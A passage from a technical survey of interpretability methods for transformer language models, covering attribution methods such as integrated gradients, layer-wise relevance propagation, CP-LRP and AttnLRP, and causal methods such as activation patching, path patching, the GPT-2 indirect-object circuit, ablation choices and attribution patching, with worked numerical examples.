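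The straight path from the baseline to the input is also a choice, and other ways of dividing credit can give different results. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The original paper argued that the straight line was the only path to satisfy certain requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have since found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under four different sets of requirements.

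### Attention maps weighted by gradients

Attention rollout produces the same scores for every possible answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made it specific to one answer by replacing each layer's attention matrix with

$$\bar{A} \;=\; I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(\nabla A_h \odot R_h\right)^{+}$$

Here $\nabla A_h$ is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to head $h$'s attention weights, $R_h$ is the relevance of those weights (explained below), $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $+$ sets negative values to zero. A head whose attention has no effect on the answer contributes nothing. The method then multiplies the matrices across layers, as in rollout.

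A 2021 version from the same group used the attention weights in place of $R_h$. According to *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026), later methods such as DIX, Grad-ECLIP and TAM also include gradients. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that the 2021 version keeps only positive values and so ignores evidence against the answer. For example, it could not show that "Oslo" made "Lyon" less likely.

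### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method first used on image classifiers, starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs to the last layer. It then divides each of these shares, called relevance, among the inputs to the layer before, and continues back to the tokens. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same throughout:

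$$\sum_i R_i^{\ell-1} \;=\; \sum_j R_j^{\ell} \;=\; f(x)$$

An early application to transformers, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), stopped partway, because it needed relevance only for ranking heads.

In a linear layer, the epsilon rule divides the relevance of each output $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$ in proportion to what each input supplied:

$$R_i \;=\; \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\, \text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

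The small number $\epsilon$ limits how large the shares become when inputs nearly cancel. In the earlier example of 5 and −4.9, setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 reduces the shares from 50 and −49 to 25 and −24.5, but half the relevance is lost. Chefer and colleagues found that this cancellation makes scores grow very large at residual connections, where the model adds two vectors, and they rescaled the scores to prevent it.

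The bias $b_j$, a constant, also receives a share of the relevance. In the earlier example, a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and two sources supply 1 each. The threshold acts as a bias of −1, so $z$ is 1. If the neuron's relevance is 1, each source gets 1 and the bias gets −1. The sources' scores match their leave-one-out effects, but the scores add up to the neuron's relevance only if the bias is counted as a source. The activation function has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

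### Why attention and normalisation break conservation

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient times input is itself a form of LRP, with the rule

$$R_i \;=\; x_i \sum_j \frac{R_j}{y_j}\, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

for a layer that turns inputs $x_i$ into outputs $y_j$ with relevance $R_j$. This let them check each part of a transformer for conservation, and two parts failed.

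The first is normalisation. Take the earlier vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and suppose the output score is its first entry divided by the length, 0.6. Gradient times input gives the first entry 0.384 and the second −0.384. These sum to zero because scaling the whole vector leaves the normalised one unchanged, so the gradient along the vector is zero. For LayerNorm, Ali and colleagues proved that only a fraction $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x])$ of the relevance is passed back, where $\varepsilon$ is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

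The second is the attention head, where a token affects the output through both its value and the attention weights. Gradient times input counts both effects in full. Under a simplifying assumption, the total relevance changes by twice the covariance between the attention scores and the copied vectors, measured along the gradient, so some heads get too much relevance and others too little.

To solve this problem, Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors constant at their observed values, then compute gradient times input as usual. In the example, the first entry now gets 0.6 and the second gets 0. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It requires only a few changes to the model's code, to stop gradients from passing through the values held constant.

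### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

CP-LRP sends all of a head's relevance through the values, so the queries and keys get none. Achtibat and colleagues object that this leaves out part of the computation. Their method, AttnLRP, gives half the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. It then passes the second half through the softmax with the rule

$$R(z_j) \;=\; z_j \Big( R(a_j) - a_j \sum_k R(a_k) \Big)$$

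where $z_j$ is the attention score of position $j$ and $a_j$ is its attention weight. Finally, it splits the result equally between the query and the key. These are the same proportions that Jantsch and colleagues chose.

The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that softmax gives equal weights even when every score is zero. They argue that this acts as a hidden bias, which should be assigned part of the relevance.

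The original two-token head shows the difference. It put weight 0.9 on the marker, whose vector scored 0.2, and weight 0.1 on "Lyon", whose vector scored 3.0. Suppose the attention scores behind these weights were 2.2 for the marker and 0 for "Lyon".

| Where the relevance goes | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, through its value | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Marker, through its key | 0 | −0.14 |
| "Lyon", through its value | 0.30 | 0.15 |
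| "Lyon", through its key | 0 | 0 |
| Current position, through its query | 0 | −0.14 |
| Total (the head's output is 0.48) | 0.48 | −0.04 |

CP-LRP gives the marker a positive score, although deleting the marker would raise the output to 3.0. AttnLRP gives it a total of −0.05, which has the right sign, but the hidden bias receives 0.52, more than the head's whole output. Adding 2 to both attention scores would also change the keys' relevance to −0.26 and 0.13, even though the attention weights and the output would stay the same.

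Both methods take about as much computation as one backward pass, and both also score neurons. For a prompt about where ice bears live, Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find the neurons behind the answer "Arctic". Switching off one neuron and activating another changed the answer to "Desert". Arras and colleagues showed that AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, needs only a modified gradient computation. Their implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. RelP, a method for estimating the effects of patching, uses similar rules.

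### Relevance for positions

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that these methods do not account for positional encodings, which represent token order. In models that add a learned position vector to each token's embedding, the epsilon rule can divide relevance between the two. If the embedding contributes 3 to an entry of the sum and the position vector contributes 1, the position vector gets a quarter of that entry's relevance.

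Llama and many other current models use rotary position encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as another factor in a product and give it half of the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to the rotated query or key. They keep a separate positional score for each layer, then add the positive parts of these scores to the token's own score.

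They tested the method by adding tokens to an empty text, most relevant first, and measuring how quickly the model recovered its prediction. For a Llama 2 7B model classifying film reviews, the method's average score was 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. For Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.377 compared with 0.365 on multiple-choice questions, and 0.562 compared with 0.559 on predicting the next token. Positional relevance alone scored nearly as well as AttnLRP on the reviews (0.771) and better than AttnLRP on the multiple-choice questions (0.374).

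The gain depends partly on how the method combines layers. Without the separate positive scores for each layer, its result on film reviews was 0.759, below AttnLRP, though it still did better on a second measure of error. So the evidence that positions carry relevance of their own is weaker than the main comparison suggests.

### The same function, different relevance

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that attributions should have implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with identical outputs on every input should get identical attributions. Different parameters can often represent the same function, and random initialization may determine which ones a network learns. Gradients and leave-one-out effects have this invariance because they depend only on the function. The researchers showed that LRP lacks it because its rules use intermediate values.

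*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's equal split has the same flaw. Its example is $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. If a network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, AttnLRP splits the output of 24 equally between $x_3$ and the product $x_1 x_2$, then splits the product's 12 equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the network computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, $x_1$ receives 12 instead of 6.

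| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out (input set to zero) | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Setting any input to zero removes the whole output, so every leave-one-out effect is 24. No method's attributions can both match these effects and add up to 24.

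You et al. also built two small attention networks without softmax to classify handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and outputs but multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so passing the invariance test doesn't make a method accurate.

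In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped. How serious the flaw is also depends on the purpose. When attribution is used to find which tokens mattered, it is reasonable to expect the same scores for two networks that always behave alike. But which heads carried the information depends on the implementation, so those scores should differ.

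### When the yardsticks disagree

Researchers often evaluate token relevance scores with a deletion test. They remove tokens one at a time, most relevant first, and plot the model's output after each removal. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. They then repeat the test with the least relevant tokens first, where a good ranking keeps the output high for as long as possible. The second curve read backwards is the result of an insertion test, which starts from an empty text and adds the most relevant tokens first. The average gap between the two curves summarises both results in one number.

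You et al. compared this gap with a direct measure of agreement, the correlation between a method's scores and leave-one-out effects. They used BERT-base models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of short texts (SST) and longer film reviews (IMDB).

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
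| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP had a slightly larger gap. On IMDB, CP-LRP was slightly ahead on every measure, although You et al. describe AttnLRP as generally ahead on insertion and deletion.

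Leave-one-out effects, shown in the last row, are correct by definition on the first yardstick, yet on IMDB their gap was less than half that of either LRP method. Repetition is a likely reason. If a long review calls a film dreadful in two places, both mentions may get low leave-one-out scores. If another method gives both high scores, the deletion test will remove them early and the output will fall sharply. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one token from an otherwise complete text, whereas the deletion curve mostly measures the combined effect of many removals, so a method can do well on one and poorly on the other.

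Both measures also give the model unnatural inputs, and the deletion curve's inputs become less natural with every step. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to formal requirements partly because they found no experimental test that could distinguish a bad attribution from faulty model behavior or from the side effects of altering the input.

You et al. switched individual layers from AttnLRP's rule to CP-LRP's to find where AttnLRP lost agreement with leave-one-out. Agreement improved most when they switched middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST. They blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on the slope at the observed scores and so misses large changes. But switching rules also removes the equal split between values and attention weights, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

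### Checking against grammar

Arras and colleagues avoided removal by choosing a task where grammar determines the right source. They used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, and checked whether each method attributed the logit difference between the verb's singular and plural forms to the subject. Besides the two LRP methods and gradients, they tested ALTI-Logit, which combines ALTI with the direct contributions to the logit but doesn't trace the MLP layers' contributions back to tokens. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

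| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

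ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP did best on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the models have mostly similar components. In the Llama examples they inspected, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to the start-of-text marker. On GPT-2, gradient times input did about as well as random scores, which fits Ali and colleagues' finding that the method loses relevance at every normalisation.

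On BERT, CP-LRP and AttnLRP rank in the opposite order from the one You and colleagues found with leave-one-out. The two evaluations use different tasks and different standards for a correct attribution. This one assumes that the model relies on the subject whenever it gets the verb right, though another word might show whether the verb should be singular or plural. Scores also depend on the benchmark's labels. An earlier version counted the first subject in each sentence as correct even when it belonged to another verb. On one measure, ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 small was about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones.

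### Backward passes as games

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes both gradients and one family of LRP rules as a game in which two players trace a path backward from the output. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop or continue, and the turn passes to the opponent when the path crosses a negative weight. An input's score is the total weight of the paths that reach it on one player's turn, minus the total weight of those that reach it on the other's. In one version of the game, the players' best strategies reproduce the gradient exactly, at least for networks with simple threshold activations.

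A second version reproduces the αβ rule, which distributes relevance separately over positive and negative contributions. With the common setting α = 2 and β = 1, inputs that contribute 5 and −4.9 to an output of 0.1 get scores of 0.2 and −0.1, so scores no longer become very large when contributions nearly cancel. The games hold attention weights at their observed values, as CP-LRP does, so they do not determine whether queries and keys should get relevance.

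Changing the players' incentives produces new attribution rules. On a vision transformer, one of these rules placed 71% of its relevance inside the object that determined the label, compared with 64% for AttnLRP. But AttnLRP did better when the researchers altered the most relevant pixels and measured the fall in the model's output, so which method does better depends on the test for images too.

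The paths also show changes that may not appear in the final scores. When the researchers replaced the vision model's weights with random numbers, its distribution of paths differed from the original about as much as an unrelated random model's did. But the heat maps from the αβ rule still had a rank correlation of about 0.45 with the originals.

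## Replacing activations inside the model

Activation patching measures a component's causal effect directly. Researchers keep the prompt the same, replace one vector inside the model, and run the later layers on the result. Removing a sentence from the prompt shows whether the answer depended on it, and patching can show which heads and layers carried the sentence's information.

The method needs two prompts that match except in one respect. In the Lyon example, the clean prompt could end with "Anna's city is" and the corrupted prompt with "Ben's city is", which changes the right answer from "Lyon" to "Oslo". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

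1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the components' outputs.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, "Lyon" minus "Oslo".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with its saved clean value.

If $D$ is the logit difference in each run, the component's score is

$$\text{score} \;=\; \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

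A score of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. Suppose the difference is 2.0 on the clean prompt, −2.0 on the corrupted one, and 1.0 after researchers restore one head's output. Restoring the head recovers 3.0 of the 4.0 gap, so its score is 0.75. Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones matter.

Activation patching locates only what differs between the two prompts. A component that represents that the answer is a city does the same thing in both runs, so it scores 0 even if the model couldn't answer without it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how to choose the second prompt to isolate a particular feature. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from an Italian translation locates where the model represents the language, while patching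 in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark.

### Restoring and corrupting

Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. It tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring back the answer. The reverse, called noising, puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the answer.

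The two tests can disagree. Putting the corrupted output of the head that scored 0.75 into the clean run might lower the logit difference only from 2.0 to 1.6, a tenth of the gap between the runs. This can happen if a second head carries the same information. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to logic gates:

| How components A and B support the answer | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
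|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either is enough | Answer restored | No effect |

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) similarly describes an idealised model in which the size of the effect of patching a component puts no limit on the size of the effect of removing it through the weights, and vice versa.

Denoising also favours late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron activates when both words are present. Restoring the neuron in a run on random words makes the model output "Prize", because the neuron's saved value already reflects both clean words, but restoring only the head doesn't, because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". Noising identifies both components.

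### Attention knockout

Attention knockout tests a link between two positions instead of a component's whole output. Researchers set the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity in every head across a chosen band of layers. Softmax turns this score into a weight of 0 and raises the remaining weights, so blocking a token in the earlier two-token head has the same effect as deleting it.

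*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used the technique to study how models recall facts. It notes that information may already have passed between the two positions in earlier layers. Information could also travel through a third position. A large drop in the answer's probability is good evidence that the link matters, but the model may still have used the source if the drop is small.

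### Path patching

Replacing a head's output changes what every later component receives, so ordinary patching can't show whether the head affects the answer directly or through another head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate the two. The method changes a sender's output only as one chosen receiver sees it:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a contrasting one, and save the activations.
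2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the contrasting prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but recompute the MLP layers.
3. Save the input that the receiver would get in this run, such as its query.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only that input, and let everything after it respond normally.

The change in the logit difference measures the effect of the path from sender to receiver, including any MLP layers between them but no other heads.

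### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, does the Mary and John task, which researchers call indirect object identification (IOI). In one of their prompts, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right name is Mary. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. It has to combine information from all three mentions of a name to do this. Wang and colleagues traced the process backwards from the output, using sentences with three unrelated names as the contrast.

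Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly supported the right name, and on average gave "Mary" an attention weight of 0.59. They then passed the vectors of various names through each head's OV circuit to check that these name-mover heads copy what they attend to. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

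Next, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four, called inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8. When they patched these paths, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The inhibition heads therefore normally reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. They attend mainly to the second "John", so they might pass on either the name itself or the position where it first appeared. To find out which, the researchers replaced the inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that changed the name, the position or both. The table shows the resulting logit difference.

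| Name clue | Original position clue | Reversed position clue |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone made the model prefer "John", while changing the name only weakened its preference for "Mary". The inhibition heads therefore mostly pass on the position of the first "John".

The pointer comes from heads that are active at the second "John". Two duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John", and two induction heads, with help from earlier heads, attend to "went", the word after the first "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs that carried a false position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as doing the same to the inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect.

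If the model works by detecting repetition, it should make more errors when "Mary" is repeated as well. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding another mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%.

In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) checked the heads' roles by training a second model to generate sentences that produce an activation close to a given one. They then looked at what the sentences had in common. For one name-mover head, these sentences all had the same indirect object. The roles they inferred for the circuit's heads agreed with Wang and colleagues' account.

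### How complete the circuit is

The full circuit has 26 heads, including eight backup heads that take over the copying if the name movers are missing. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference.

They then tested completeness by knocking out the same heads in both the circuit and the whole model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the two should still perform alike. Random sets of heads and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. But a search for the worst-case sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

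The 87% is weak evidence on this point. A smaller circuit without the backup and opposing heads came closer to the whole model's logit difference than the full circuit did, within 0.1, even though it was more obviously incomplete. The full circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which kept running in these tests. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all of them were knocked out.

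### Choosing the prompt and the metric

Zhang and Nanda searched for the same heads with ordinary patching. When they corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", they found three of the four inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first mention of each name instead, almost every version of the test found all three name movers. A search that uses only one corrupted prompt can therefore miss important components, and Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several.

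Causal tracing, an early form of patching, adds random noise to the embeddings of key tokens, then restores some of the original activations. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring MLP outputs showed a clear peak around layer 16. Zhang and Nanda found that this peak was two to five times as high when they added noise as when they swapped in a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Part of the original peak also came from restoring several neighbouring layers at once, which had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each alone.

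Noise may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the missing information. In the IOI task, the name movers still focused on one name after the names were swapped, but noise made them divide their attention between the two (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the inhibition heads' values recovered all of the logit difference after a swap, but only 49% after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in similar tokens whenever possible.

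The results also depend on the metric. With the second name swapped, the right answer had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. A head that works against the answer could lower this by at most 0.03, so measuring probability revealed only one of the two heads that do this, while measuring the logit difference revealed both.

But the logit difference can also be misleading. In the Lyon example, a replacement that damaged the model so much that it gave both cities the same logit would raise the difference from −2.0 to 0, for a score of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately and comparing several metrics, though they trust the logit difference most. They suggest making small changes to the prompt when searching for components, and using a wide range of prompts when testing a finished circuit.

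The benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) supplies a fixed contrasting prompt for every example. This makes methods easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the chosen contrast is the right one.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

Researchers can also knock out a component without a matched prompt. Suppose a head's output along some direction averages 5.0 across many prompts and is 5.2 on the current one. Zero ablation replaces the 5.2 with 0, which also removes a constant part that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation substitutes 5.0, removing only the 0.2 specific to this prompt. Resample ablation substitutes the value from another prompt, perhaps 4.7, so the result depends on which prompt is used. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes a fourth option, optimal ablation, which substitutes learned constants.

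Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit with different ablation methods. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Removing individual connections outside the circuit, rather than whole heads, gave higher scores. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

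Even the order of averaging changed the circuit's score. Suppose the whole model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the differences before computing a percentage gives 98%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, so a good average can hide many poor matches.

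These choices can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about position. This connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with identical information from another text. Three automated search methods based on resampling seemed to make mistakes when compared with the zero-ablation circuit, but perfectly recovered the resample-ablation circuit.

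For the IOI task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only what determines which name the model outputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers mean ablation to patching between matched prompts, because patching misses essential parts whose activations are the same in both prompts.

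Recent results differ on how much the replacement value matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.60 with zero ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's own method, which accounts for the backups' dependence on other heads, scored 0.94 to 0.97 across all four replacement values tested, so the choice of experiment mattered more here than the replacement value. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes the stricter standard of proving that a circuit stays faithful across a range of replacement values.

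### Circuits in larger and newer models

In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that a small set of heads again had most of the direct effect on the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, cite later studies that found consistent IOI circuits across Pythia models of different sizes. Other studies they cite found that the circuits for individual prompts fall into several families, and that the original circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

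Bayat Makou and colleagues ran an automated patching search 75 times on five Pythia models, using a task that requires copying a token from an earlier sequence. The searches found different circuits that worked about equally well, even when the inputs came from the same distribution, so one search doesn't identify the only possible circuit. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeating the search and keeping the connections that recur is therefore a practical safeguard.

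They also found that keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. On the IOI task, however, Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they tested individual connections. Keeping the extra connections can therefore raise or lower the score, so a circuit made of connections has to be tested by removing connections.

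Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI. They used two fast methods that estimate patching effects from a backward pass. Within each task, the highest-scoring heads and MLP layers were mostly the same across examples, and for most tasks removing them did more harm than removing random components. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method and 5.4 with the other.

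The circuits for different tasks share many of the same MLP layers. This was true with both zero and mean ablation, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't show that a component is specific to the task. The choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but typically only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example were also selected in at least half of the others.

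## Estimating many replacements at once

Exact patching takes a separate run of the model for every component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations, one for each neuron at each position, in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. Testing the connections between components also takes many runs. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) counts more than 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B, even with each MLP layer treated as a single component.

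### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one set of gradients. Researchers run the model on the original prompt and on a contrasting one, save the activations, and run one backward pass from the output score $M$ on the original prompt. If a component outputs $c$ on the original prompt and $c'$ on the contrasting one, the estimated effect of replacing $c$ with $c'$ is

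$$\hat\Delta \;=\; (c' - c) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial c}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component. The formula resembles gradient times input, but it multiplies the gradient by the difference in activation between the two prompts instead of by the activation itself.

Suppose the output score depends on one activation as $M(a) = a^2$, and patching changes $a$ from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so multiplying it by the change in $a$ gives an estimate of 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect. The estimate is too small because the gradient rises to 6 as $a$ goes from 1 to 3. The missing 4 is the second-order term, half the second derivative times the squared change (½ × 2 × 2²). If patching instead changes $a$ from 3 to 1, the true effect is −8 and the estimate is 6 × (−2) = −12, which is 50% too large in magnitude.

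Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to rank components, then patch the highest-ranked ones to measure their effects exactly. This second step catches estimates that are too high. Components whose estimates are far too low are never patched, so the researchers focus their corrections on underestimates.

### Edges and averaged gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. As Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, the score for the edge from component $i$ to component $j$ combines the change in $i$'s output with the gradient at $j$'s input $h_j$:

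$$\hat\Delta_{ij} \;=\; (c'_i - c_i) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_j}$$

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) builds a circuit by keeping the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. This doesn't work with some output scores, such as KL divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero.

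EAP-IG adapts integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. For $M(a) = a^2$, the gradient rises evenly from 2 to 6 as $a$ goes from 1 to 3. Multiplying its average, 4, by the change in $a$ gives the correct effect of 8. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses five points, which takes five times as long as EAP. With one point the method is the same as EAP, and with two it produced an unfaithful circuit for the task of completing a sentence with a later year. Three or more points gave similarly faithful circuits on all three tasks tested. The individual scores still didn't match the effects of exact patching closely, so a method can select a good set of edges without estimating each edge's effect accurately.

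### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Attribution patching gives poor estimates when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. For the earlier head with a weight of 0.99 on "Lyon", patching a key to make the two attention scores equal causes a fall of 1.37, but the gradient estimate is only 0.13.

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. In this example the new weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the estimate is the full 1.37. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys this way takes less computation than two forward passes.

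AtP\* also addresses components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers. For example, if the direct effect is 10 and the effect through later layers is −9, the true total is 1. Overestimating the size of the −9 by 10% would reduce the estimated total to 0.1, and the component could fall far down the ranking. AtP\* therefore repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. This takes up to one extra backward pass per layer.

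Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching needed far fewer than alternatives such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* improved on it. On a prompt about a city's country, recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement for attention components. Blocking gradients raised the ranking of a few important neurons that the plain estimate had ranked too low, but it helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another. To check for components that AtP\* still missed, they patched random subsets of the low-ranked ones and calculated an upper bound on the largest remaining effect.

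### Attention that shifts to a duplicate

Edin and colleagues identified another problem, which arises when two positions hold the same information. Suppose a head has attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Removing the first position's attention score moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both scores would reduce it to 0. The gradient misses this joint effect, as the formula for one attention score $z_j$ shows:

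$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_j} \;=\; a_j \sum_{k} a_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

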